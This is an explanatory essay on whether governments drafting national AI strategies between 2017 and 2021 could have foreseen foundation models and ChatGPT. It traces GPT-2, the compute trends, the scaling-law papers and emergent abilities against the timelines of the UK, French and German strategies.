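# Whether governments could have foreseen foundation models before 2022

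## What governments are said to have missed

A national AI strategy sets out how a government will support the development of artificial intelligence and spread its benefits. Canada published the first in 2017. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, reported that 32 countries had a strategy by December 2020 and another 22 were working on one. *G20.AI* (2022), from the Indian think tank ORF, put the total at more than 60 in five years.

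Most of these strategies dealt with research funding, skills, data and the use of AI in particular industries. *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021), written for the OECD, charts the sectors that 21 governments had singled out. All 21 chose health care, and nearly all chose transport. The chart has sixteen rows, from agriculture to telecommunications, but none for a single AI model that many sectors would share. This is weak evidence about what anyone was thinking. The paper does mention a task force on computing capacity that the OECD formed in early 2021, and it calls AI a "general-purpose technology". But that phrase, which also applies to electricity, describes AI as a whole rather than any one system.

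On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use on the web. Within two months it had 100 million monthly users, which the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Foundation models in the public sector* (2023) calls the fastest growth of any consumer application in history. Governments then moved quickly. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce (UK government, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*), and in June the European Parliament adopted a version of the EU's AI Act with duties for developers of foundation models. Taiwan started a $7.4 million project that year to build its own language model, and in 2024 France spent about $44 million on some 1,500 new AI chips for a public supercomputer. Both figures come from *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (2024), by the Washington think tank CNAS.

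China's rules on "deep synthesis" (media that software generates or alters) suggest that governments did not all take notice of generative AI at the same time. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) dates the rules to November 2022, the month that ended with ChatGPT's release, so they can't have been a reaction to it.

Still, the contrast is large, and critics have since argued that governments had public warning of these models and failed to act on it. Whether they are right depends on what the models are, what exactly a government might have predicted about them, and how much a drafting team could have taken in before its deadline.

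### Language models and pretraining

A language model is a program that predicts text. When someone types "I'll be home in ten", a phone's keyboard suggests "minutes" by calculating a probability for each word that might come next. ChatGPT uses the same kind of calculation at a vastly larger scale. It produces whole paragraphs by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it to the text.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of the model's size. Training sets their values. The training program runs through a body of text, compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that this word would have had a higher probability. Training compute is the total number of calculations in this process. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount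 of text, and the Ada Lovelace Institute puts the cost of one training run in the millions of pounds.

Loss is the measure of how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p$ to the word that really came next, the loss on that word is $-\ln p$. Over a text of $N$ words, the loss is the average:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

If a phone keyboard gives "minutes" a probability of 0.9 of being the next word and the user types it, the loss is about 0.1. If the keyboard had given it a probability of only 0.1, the loss would be 2.3. Real systems predict fragments of words, but the idea is the same. Lower loss is better, though nobody expects zero, since people's sentences aren't fully predictable. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as parameters, data or training compute grow. Such a formula doesn't predict which tasks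 a model can do. A drop in loss from 2.3 to 2.2 is a real improvement in prediction, but it doesn't show whether the model can now draft a decent letter.

A government would care about word prediction because developers can later adapt the resulting model to many tasks. Previously, they built a separate system for each task. A tax office that wanted to sort its post, translate foreign letters and flag complaints would need three systems, since one trained to sort post would be useless for translation. Each system would need its own round of training and its own collection of examples, many of them labelled by hand.

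In pretraining, the developer first trains one model to predict the next word across a large body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word is already there as the answer. This stage is expensive, but the tax office can then adapt the finished model to each of its jobs fairly cheaply. It can fine-tune the model, which means training it briefly on examples of the job. Or it can use few-shot learning, in which a clerk types a handful of examples into the prompt and the model does the task without further training.

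In August 2021 researchers at Stanford coined the name "foundation model" for a model trained once on broad data at large scale that can then be adapted to many different tasks. Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), are foundation models for text. Other foundation models handle images or control robots. EU lawmakers use the term "general-purpose AI" for AI that can serve many purposes and has no single intended one. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, notes that people often use these terms interchangeably. No strategy from 2019 could contain the words "foundation model", so a fair reader has to look for the idea under other words.

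### Three different forecasts

"Governments should have seen it coming" can refer to at least three predictions, and people can easily switch between them mid-argument.

The technical forecast was that larger language models would keep improving and do many tasks. The evidence came from experiments that measured how loss fell as models grew and how each new model scored on tests it had no special training for. Anyone with some technical training could read those results as they came out, but the results didn't show whether the trend would hold at sizes no one had tried, or whether lower loss would keep leading to useful abilities.

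The policy forecast is that a few expensive models from a few firms would underlie many uses and therefore need their own policy. The relevant facts are economic: what a training run costs, who owns enough chips, and how many products depend on one supplier. But whether such models need their own policy is a judgement that no fact settles. A government could accept that hundreds of products will share one model and still prefer to regulate the products, because the harm happens in a clinic or a bank, where a regulator already has powers. The counterargument is that a flaw in the shared model appears in all of the products at once, and that the bank cannot inspect what it bought. Both positions are reasonable, so a strategy with no section on such models might reflect either ignorance or a deliberate choice.

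The adoption forecast is that such a model would reach mass public use within a year or two. Loss curves and chip prices help little with this forecast, because adoption depends on price, product design and what people find fun or useful. History was also a poor guide. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives about 80 years for the steam engine to reach lower-income countries, 40 for electricity and 20 for the internet, whereas middle-income countries made up half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. An official in 2021 had only the first three numbers. A popular phone app might have been a better comparison, since a website needs no new railways or power lines, but the right comparison is much easier to pick now than it was then.

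These forecasts are separate, so a verdict on one doesn't apply to the others. Someone in 2020 could have been confident that language models would improve, but also sure that they would stay inside software tools the public never saw. A government also didn't need to foresee ChatGPT's popularity to want a policy for models that many businesses were about to build on.

### How a government writes an AI strategy

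The process often starts outside the drafting team, with a report, roadmap or white paper that calls for a strategy. A minister or head of government then assigns the drafting to a ministry, most often the one for technology, the economy or science. Galindo and colleagues found that officials most commonly consult through expert groups and workshops. Other ministries then clear the text, and the government publishes it. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya (2025), in *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank handbook, estimate that the process usually takes 8 to 10 months.

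Advice at the time for those drafting national AI strategies focused more on their own country than on the technology. The World Economic Forum's *A Framework for Developing a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019) recommended starting from national strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, then setting targets and choosing a few strategic sectors. Its headings for opportunities and threats are the innovation ecosystem, adoption by industry, adoption by the public sector, and international collaboration. A team could complete this analysis without asking what AI systems would be able to do in three years.

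The making of Britain's 2021 AI strategy is unusually well documented. In January, the AI Council, an independent committee that advised the government, published a roadmap with 16 recommendations. The central one was to write a national strategy, according to the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021). Ministers agreed in March. The UK government's announcement, *New strategy to unleash the transformational power of Artificial Intelligence*, already listed the points of focus: economic growth, responsible development, and resilience through skills and research. The minutes of the AI Council (2021) record that on 11 March an official took members through the strategy's "emerging vision and priorities".

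So an outline existed three months before the public survey, which the Council ran with the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research. The survey closed on 20 June, according to the notice in Scottish AI's *Help shape the UK AI Strategy*, and received over 400 responses. An OECD database entry for the *AI Ecosystem Survey Summary Report*, added in 2025, shows that the survey's questions followed the themes of the January roadmap. On 9 September officials presented the strategy's three pillars and the actions under each, according to minutes by the AI Council (2021). The government laid the strategy before Parliament on 22 September. It was published eight months after the roadmap, which is close to the World Bank's figure.

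Clearance, the step outsiders see least, requires other departments to agree to the text. The finance ministry's agreement matters most, because a promise in a strategy can become a claim on the budget. At the September meeting, members discussed how the document would interact with the Spending Review, the Treasury's budget-setting round. The published version connects the strategy to eight other government plans, reviews and strategies, three of which were still unpublished at the time. Two secretaries of state signed the foreword. One of them, Nadine Dorries, had replaced Oliver Dowden, the minister who announced the strategy in March.

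If an important paper appears in July or August of such a year, the survey has already closed and the pillars are more or less fixed. An official who wants to add a section needs someone to vouch for the paper, a minister who cares, and fresh agreement from departments that thought they had finished. The document is also supposed to last ten years, which is a reason to be wary of a result that is six weeks old. A late addition is still possible. The AI Council had members from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and from Microsoft's research arm, so officials could hear technical news through it. But a late addition would take unusual effort, and it seems unfair to blame anyone much for not making one.

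That excuse does not apply to older evidence. GPT-3 had been out for sixteen months when Britain published its strategy. Brazil is harder to judge because GPT-3 appeared while the government was still preparing its strategy. Brazil announced a public consultation in December 2019, as CIFAR's *Building an AI World* notes, and published the strategy in April 2021, almost a year after GPT-3 appeared.

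### Signals and official documents, 2017 to 2022

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overrate how predictable an outcome was after learning what happened, and psychologists have measured it in experiments. Checking dates gives some protection against it, because drafters could only have read what was already available. The table covers only the main entries; the AI Index lists many more national strategies from the same years.

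| Date | Kind | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Official document | Canada announces the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy |
| July 2017 | Official document | China publishes its Next Generation AI Development Plan |
| March 2018 | Official document | France presents "AI for Humanity" |
| April 2018 | Official document | Britain agrees its AI Sector Deal with industry |
| November 2018 | Official document | Germany adopts its AI strategy |
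| December 2018 | Official document | The European Commission publishes the Coordinated Plan on AI |
| February 2019 | Official document | The United States launches the American AI Initiative |
| February 2019 | Signal | OpenAI announces the language model GPT-2 |
| May 2019 | Official document | OECD countries adopt their AI Principles |
| October 2019 | Official document | Russia publishes its national AI strategy |
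| November 2019 | Official document | Singapore publishes its national AI strategy |
| January 2020 | Signal | OpenAI researchers publish scaling laws for language models |
| May 2020 | Signal | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper |
| January 2021 | Official advice | Britain's AI Council publishes its AI Roadmap |
| March 2021 | Official document | The US National Security Commission on AI publishes its final report |
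| April 2021 | Official document | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| August 2021 | Signal | Stanford researchers publish their report on foundation models |
| September 2021 | Official document | Britain publishes its National AI Strategy |
| November 2021 | Official document | Slovenia, chairing the Council of the EU, circulates AI Act text on general-purpose AI |
| March 2022 | Signal | DeepMind researchers publish a revised scaling law |
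| November 2022 | Signal | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

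## GPT-2 and the first national strategies, 2017 to 2019

Canada announced the first national AI strategy in March 2017. Three months later, researchers at Google published the transformer, a design for translation software that developers have since used for nearly every large language model. Governments were writing their first strategies while the technology was still being developed, so a fair judgement of each strategy depends on which results came out before it.

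Earlier translation programs read a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary. This was slow, since the program couldn't start on the tenth word until it had finished the ninth, and details from the beginning of a long passage tended to drop out of the summary. A transformer processes all the words of a passage together and calculates how much each word matters to each of the others. In the sentence "The clerk put the letter in a drawer because it was confidential", a trained transformer can give "letter" a large weight and "drawer" a small one when it processes "it".

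To get these weights, the model turns each word $i$ into three lists of numbers, which researchers call a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key lists. The model then represents word $i$ by the weighted average $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, and repeats the whole operation several times. Nobody writes a rule about pronouns, because training sets the parameters that produce the three lists. And since the model can work out the weights for all the words at once, many chips can share the job, which made it practical to train bigger models on more text.

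In June 2018 OpenAI used this design for its first GPT, which it pretrained on a collection of books to predict the next word. Google's BERT followed in October, pretrained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides of the gap. Researchers fine-tuned each model separately for tasks such as answering questions about a paragraph, and often beat systems designed for a single task. This was good evidence that one pretrained model could serve many language tasks. But each task still needed its own labelled examples, and the tasks were mostly academic tests.

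### "AI and Compute"

A month before the first GPT, OpenAI published the analysis usually known as "AI and Compute" (the page is now titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*), which estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems. If a paper described its model in enough detail, the researchers counted the calculations. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the days of training, and assumed that the chips were doing useful work about a third of the time. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

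The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system from 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months (OpenAI first said 3.5), which is roughly tenfold growth a year. Growth at the pace of Moore's law, the rule of thumb for progress in computer hardware, would have been 12-fold over the same period.

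OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years, but warned that cost would eventually stop it and that past growth couldn't be used to predict when. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) tried to estimate the date. The price of a calculation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment had to be rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He put AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and assumed that no company would spend more than $20 billion on a single experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. Companies would reach that limit, a 2,000-fold increase, in 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government willing to spend 1% of American GDP could continue for five or six years, and much cheaper specialised chips might extend the limit to ten.

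This is a strong objection to extending the trend line into the 2030s, but a much weaker one for someone planning in 2018, since Carey put even the limit for private companies in 2022. He stressed, however, that his figures were upper bounds and that the growth could stop earlier if AI research paid off less than people hoped.

The analysis had a different weakness when it came to language models, because nothing in it showed that they would soon be the systems needing the most computing. AlphaGo Zero took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, by Carey's figure. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day.) The transformer took 0.089, about 20,000 times less, and OpenAI listed it in an appendix of important results that had needed only modest computing. Two years later, OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reported that the transformer had overtaken an older translation system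 with 61 times less training compute. An official reading the 2018 chart would reasonably have concluded that games were where the most computing was being used.

Congress heard about the trend almost immediately. On 26 June 2018 two subcommittees of the House Science Committee held a hearing, and the charter in the committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists understanding the difference between narrow and general AI as one of its purposes. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the subcommittees the 300,000-fold figure in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* and said that current technology allowed substantial increases every year for at least five more years. The first achievement he listed was a system that played the video game Dota. He mentioned the first GPT in a parenthesis, as an example of a model that could learn from unlabelled books. His list of hard tasks for future AI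 included chemistry experiments, drug design, surgery and fleets of self-driving cars, but it did not include office work.

Brockman had emphasized the language model more in an interview the day before. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018), he contrasted it with a world that depended on "very rare, precious labeled datasets". This was probably the most useful thing anyone at OpenAI told the public that month, because the European strategies of 2018 heavily emphasized data.

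### What France and Germany expected of AI

The French government's plan of March 2018 drew on *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. The report's title page lists a senior researcher from Inria, the national computer-science institute, and an engineer from the defence procurement agency among his team, so France had technical people working on its strategy.

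The Villani mission also wrote a short explainer for general readers, *What is Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It described AI as "more of an ambition" than a defined area of research. The ambition was to understand human thinking by building processes that imitate it. The explainer added that each algorithm rests on a mix of techniques, including semantic analysis (working out what text means), and that developers must combine these with knowledge of the field where they apply them. Language software fits this description easily. A model that is trained once and then used in medicine, law and customer service fits less well, because in the description developers add specialist knowledge to each application separately.

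The policy followed from a similar view. Villani's team call data the raw material of AI in the edition of the report at AI for Humanity, and their first recommendation is an aggressive policy to open up and circulate it. DataGovHub's *France AI Strategy*, a university summary, also puts open data first among the plan's six goals, focusing on health care, the environment, transport and defence. The aim was to restore a balance of power between smaller and larger companies.

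This was sensible advice about the AI of early 2018. If a medical AI system has to learn from labelled scans, whoever holds the scans has an advantage, and a state with a national health service holds a lot of them. A pretrained language model learns from unlabelled text on the public web, so the advantage moves towards whoever can pay for the training. The French team had noticed that a few large companies might dominate AI, which is close to the policy forecast, though they expected the dominance to come from data. But their report appeared three months before the first GPT, when the best public example of a transformer was a good translation program.

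The German Federal Government adopted its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) on 15 November 2018, a month after Google's BERT paper. The ministries for research, economic affairs and labour prepared it jointly. According to de.digital's *Federal Government adopts Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), they received 109 comments in an online consultation and held six specialist forums, and the participants were associations, organisations, institutions and businesses. This process was a good way to find out what German industry wanted from AI, but it was unlikely to alert the ministries to such a recent paper unless a participant mentioned it.

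The government also presented AI as a source of productivity. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* page on de.digital, revised after 2021, cites a forecast that AI would add about €32 billion to manufacturing output over five years, a third of the growth expected in that sector. A ministry can act on this forecast because it knows who the manufacturers are and can help them buy and install the technology. The forecast does not depend on whether each factory gets its own system or all of them rent the same one.

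The European Commission's Coordinated Plan came out in December 2018, so it too predates GPT-2. Searching these three documents for "language model" would be a poor test of foresight, because drafters in Berlin or Brussels could have reported at most that two pretrained models had done very well on academic tests.

### GPT-2 and its slow release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes it as a direct enlargement of the first GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text. The text came from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up.

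The researchers then gave GPT-2 standard tests without any training on the tests' own material. They call this the "zero-shot" setting.

| Test | Task | GPT-2 | Previous best | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | Say what a pronoun refers to | 70.7% | 63.7% | over 92% |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 63.2% | 59.2% | over 95% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | Supply a missing noun | 93.3% | 85.7% | 96% |
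| Children's Book Test, names | Supply a missing name | 89.1% | 82.3% | 92% |

OpenAI also reported perplexity, which is $e^L$ for a loss of $L$. A perplexity of 99 means that the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice among 99 equally likely words. GPT-2 lowered perplexity on LAMBADA from 99 to 8.6, which is equivalent to lowering the loss from 4.6 to about 2.2.

These tests all involve predicting or interpreting text, so it isn't very surprising that a better predictor does better on them. The results on translation, summarising and answering questions were more interesting. With the right prompt, GPT-2 could do a little of each, although nobody had trained it to. It did them badly, and OpenAI acknowledged that its scores were far below those of specialised systems. Its longer texts sometimes described fires burning under water, and even on familiar subjects such as Brexit only about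 half of its samples were reasonable.

In the same post, the researchers wrote that they expected performance on these tasks "to increase further with more compute and data". They published this technical forecast almost four years before ChatGPT was released. They called it a hypothesis, which was fair because they had trained GPT-2 in only four sizes and the largest still translated poorly. They also listed products that such models might make possible, including writing assistants and "more capable dialogue agents".

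Most of the public argument was about OpenAI's decision to hold back the full model, which it feared people would use to produce fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam on a large scale. OpenAI first published only the smallest version, which MIT Technology Review put at about 8% of the full model's size, and said it was not sure this was the right decision. It released a version with 345 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. Between releases, outside partners studied the larger models for possible misuse.

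Many researchers replied that OpenAI had overstated the danger. They pointed out that the text was often incoherent, that people could already write propaganda cheaply, and that secrecy made the results harder to check. Some suspected a publicity stunt. The critics turned out to be mostly right about the danger. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published in August, said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change the company's plans. OpenAI released the full model in November, so it presumably had not found anything very alarming. By then other groups had released larger language models, as OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019) acknowledges.

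But the quarrel made it easy to confuse whether GPT-2 was dangerous with whether it was important. An official who followed it in the press could have concluded by November that GPT-2 was a false alarm. That would have been about right for fake news in 2019, but it had no bearing on whether one model could learn many tasks from plain text. Material on that question was available. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) discusses misuse at length, but it also lists help with prose, poetry and programming among the benefits of large language models.

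### How GPT-2 reached Congress

On 13 June 2019 the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes, which are realistic fake video, images or audio made with AI. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, was one of four witnesses. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2019) includes a section on GPT-2. He began it by writing that "the main thing to know" was that OpenAI had built the model as part of its research towards artificial general intelligence. He explained that OpenAI had trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, then looked at which abilities emerged, including crude translation and summarising. He added in a footnote that larger versions tend to be better at a variety of tasks.

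The committee had the technical forecast in writing from the company that made it, but the most important part was in a footnote. Clark mainly discussed fake media, and most of his recommendations were about detecting it.

Nobody mentions GPT-2 or language models in the 79-page transcript of the House Intelligence Committee's hearing, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019). The chairman, Adam Schiff, began by playing clips of a cloned voice, a "puppet master" video that controlled its target's head movements, and a swapped face, and he showed four portraits of people who did not exist. He then warned that a troll farm could use text-generating algorithms to flood social media with false stories. Members asked who should label fakes, whether platforms should be liable for them, how to protect satire, and whether other countries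 would extradite the culprits.

The deepfake framing also misled members about the economics of AI. Clark had written that a desktop computer with a good graphics card was enough to develop a deepfake system, and another witness, David Doermann, told them that a high-school student could train one overnight. Both were right about deepfakes. If AI in general were that easy to develop, the danger would come from millions of anonymous users, and the sensible response would be to police what they post. The policy forecast instead describes training so expensive that only a few companies can do it, which means a government could, in principle, talk to all of them.

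This is limited evidence, because the committee had called the hearing about deepfakes and its members asked about deepfakes. Clark's appearance before the House Science Committee thirteen days later is a better test, because that hearing covered the social and ethical implications of AI as a whole. GPT-2 would have been a natural example of where the field was going, but the second *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019) left it out. Clark said he would keep to the kinds of AI with the most commercial interest, and named two: systems that classify things, such as faces or rotten fruit, and systems that predict something and then act. He repeated the 300,000-fold figure but illustrated progress with image recognition, speech recognition and games.

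This seems to me the most telling document of the period.

It is hard to blame legislators for not asking about GPT-2 if OpenAI's own policy director did not think it belonged in an overview of AI for them. The officials in these hearings treated machine-written text as a disinformation problem, which was mostly how the experts had presented it to them.

### What a careful drafter could have concluded by the end of 2019

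Russia published its strategy in October 2019 and Singapore in November. If drafting took the usual 8 to 10 months, both governments started at about the time OpenAI announced GPT-2, so their drafters could have taken it into account, unlike those in France and Germany.

A careful strategy drafter could reasonably have written that models pretrained on unlabelled text would probably keep improving and might replace many separate language tools. Three models in nine months had shown that this pretraining carried over to many language tasks. GPT-2 had shown traces of this without any fine-tuning, and its larger versions did better. Promising further progress would still have been rash, because GPT-2 was poor at most of the jobs an office would want done, and the claim that size would fix this came from a company that was hiring people to work on it.

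The evidence for the policy forecast was thinner and mixed. The compute trend suggested that the largest experiments would soon be too expensive for universities, so OpenAI, in an addendum to its analysis, advised governments to consider more funding for academic research. But anyone could download the full GPT-2 for free from November 2019, and OpenAI had said in May that many groups could already train something like the 345-million-parameter version. A drafter who looked only at language models would have seen the technology spreading and little sign that a few firms would control it.

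Governments had almost nothing on which to base the adoption forecast. OpenAI had named dialogue agents as a possible use, but that was little help in predicting how many people would want one, or when.

The drafter could have recommended with some confidence that the government monitor AI progress. OpenAI had been asking for this since at least April 2018, when Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, urged another House panel to take up measuring and forecasting AI. Brockman repeated the request that June, the GPT-2 post included it, and Clark made it at both hearings in 2019, the second time as a call for a publicly funded "weather forecasting service" for AI. OpenAI had an interest in governments taking its field seriously, but the proposal would have cost little and didn't require anyone to believe the company's predictions. A few technical staff could have run each new model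 on the same set of tasks and told ministers whether the scores were rising.

Such a team would have had its first important paper to read within weeks, when OpenAI researchers published scaling laws for language models in January 2020. These laws quantified how much a model should improve as it got larger.

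## The scaling-law papers of 2020 and what they could predict

Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had found laws of this kind two years earlier. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained systems for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on increasing amounts of the same data, which took about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields the error followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data cut the error by the same percentage. The cut was about 4% for models that predicted words, whereas theory had suggested at least 29%, and the team couldn't explain the difference. Better model designs lowered the error at every data size but didn't make it fall any faster as the data grew.

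"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" came out in December 2017, after China's AI plan and before France's. Its language models used designs older than the transformer, and the team concluded that these models would need far more data to get much better. Someone drafting a national AI plan who read the paper would have learned that language software was improving reliably but slowly.

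### The three power laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) reported a similar study of transformers. The team, mostly from OpenAI, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, the size of GPT-2. The training data ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words and word fragments) and came from web pages chosen in much the same way as GPT-2's. The team then measured the loss on text kept out of training.

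They fitted one formula for each of the three things a developer can increase:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}\qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}\qquad L(C)=\left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{\alpha_C}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. $D$ is the amount of training data in tokens. $C$ is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, assuming the developer uses it as efficiently as possible. The exponents $\alpha_N$, $\alpha_D$ and $\alpha_C$ set how fast the loss falls. The constants $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ come from the fit and have no deeper meaning, because they depend on how the researchers split text into tokens.

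| What grows | Exponent | Constant | Loss after doubling | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | $8.8\times10^{13}$ | 95% of before | about 9,000-fold |
| Data | 0.095 | $5.4\times10^{13}$ tokens | 94% of before | about 1,500-fold |
| Training compute | 0.050 | $3.1\times10^{8}$ petaflop/s-days | 97% of before | about 1,000,000-fold |

The last two columns follow from the exponents. Each formula applies only when nothing else limits the model's performance. For example, a huge model trained on one year of a local newspaper would gain nothing from more parameters.

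The trend fit the results very closely, even though the largest model had about two million times as many parameters as the smallest, and the researchers saw no sign of it weakening among the largest models. The loss also fell in parallel on books and Wikipedia articles, although the models had trained only on the web pages. The model's shape had little effect on the loss. A model that repeated the transformer's basic operation 6 times came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's shape, which repeated it 48 times. So a developer could get a lower loss by spending more, without waiting for a better design.

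Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. With ten times the compute, they would make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. This was nearly the opposite of the French plan's emphasis on data.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledged that no theory explained its formulas, so it was unclear when to trust them. It also showed that two of its trends must eventually contradict each other, because data would grow too slowly to support the predicted fall in loss. It estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days, but warned that these figures could be ten times higher or lower.

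### From 1.5 billion to 175 billion parameters

Suppose that an official reading the paper in early 2020 had wanted to know what a model much larger than GPT-2 would be like. A size of 175 billion parameters is a convenient choice, because OpenAI published GPT-3 at that size four months later. If data is not a limit, the constant cancels:

$$\frac{L(175\text{ billion})}{L(1.5\text{ billion})}=\left(\frac{1.5}{175}\right)^{0.076}\approx 0.70$$

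With the paper's constant added back, the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.60, which means perplexity falls from 10 equally likely choices to 5.

The official could have concluded that such a model would probably predict text much better than GPT-2. The calculation is for a model 117 times larger than any the researchers had trained, but their trend had already held over a two-million-fold range. The figure of 0.70 is a best case. By the paper's rule for avoiding overfitting (when a model memorises its training text instead of learning from it), a model of this size would need about a trillion tokens, roughly 45 times the team's entire collection.

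The official could also have estimated the cost. Under the paper's rule for dividing a compute budget, a model 117 times larger needs almost 700 times the training compute. Very few organisations could pay for that, and the next step up would cost far more.

But a loss ratio of 0.70 doesn't mean 30% fewer mistakes in translation, or 30% less work for a clerk. Because the loss is an average, one new skill can hardly change it. If one token in a text of 1,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model learns to do the sum, its loss on that token might fall from 2.3 to 0.1. The average would then fall by only about 0.002, too little to notice on a graph.

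Kaplan and colleagues made the same point in their discussion, writing that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared this to economic growth, where a steady total doesn't show which inventions are behind it. They left it to later work to determine whether lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks.

### Images, video and mathematics

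In October 2020 an overlapping group, mostly at OpenAI, extended the laws beyond text. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers on images, video, pictures with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. In each case the loss fitted the formula

$$L(x)=L_\infty+\left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $x$ is the number of parameters or the training compute, and $x_0$ and $\alpha$ are again a fitted constant and exponent. The new term, $L_\infty$, is the loss that would remain however large the model grew. For text the researchers could not estimate it, even with results from GPT-3, so nobody knew how much room for improvement was left.

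The exponents for parameters were 0.13 for small images, 0.16 for mathematics and 0.24 for video, compared with 0.07 for language. They apply only to the part of the loss above $L_\infty$, so they don't show that video models were improving faster in any useful sense. The team was surprised that the best model size grew with compute at almost the same rate in every field.

The paper also had some evidence that lower loss led to better performance on a task. The researchers fine-tuned their image models to name the object in a picture. Larger models made fewer errors, even after their loss at generating images had almost stopped falling.

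This made the technical forecast more plausible, because the same design had now scaled smoothly on several kinds of data. It was weaker evidence that one model would serve many uses, because the team trained a separate model for each kind of data, except for the models that combined pictures with captions.

### Why the loss was predictable and the abilities were not

An appendix to the October paper illustrates the gap between loss and ability. The researchers asked GPT-3 models of different sizes what 6 times 4 is. The smallest favoured small numbers close to those in the question, somewhat larger ones favoured multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave 24 with high confidence. When asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, middle-sized models answered George Washington both times. The loss on the right answer fell smoothly as the models grew, but a person using them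 would have seen only wrong answers until, at some size, the answers became right.

Sixteen months later, several of the same researchers made this their main argument in a paper meant partly for policymakers. By then they worked at Anthropic, another AI company, as did Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argued that developers could predict a model's overall loss but not its specific abilities. They compared this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to forecast than a particular day. Their three main examples came from earlier papers:

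| Task | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers (GPT-3) | under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (DeepMind's Gopher) | under 30% below 6 billion, where guessing gives 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing short programs (Google models) | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

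The addition results are the most striking, because someone who had tested only the models below 6 billion parameters would have seen almost no sign of this ability and could reasonably have concluded that language models can't do arithmetic. The programming example is less convincing, since a rise from 6% to 13% still leaves the model failing most of the time.

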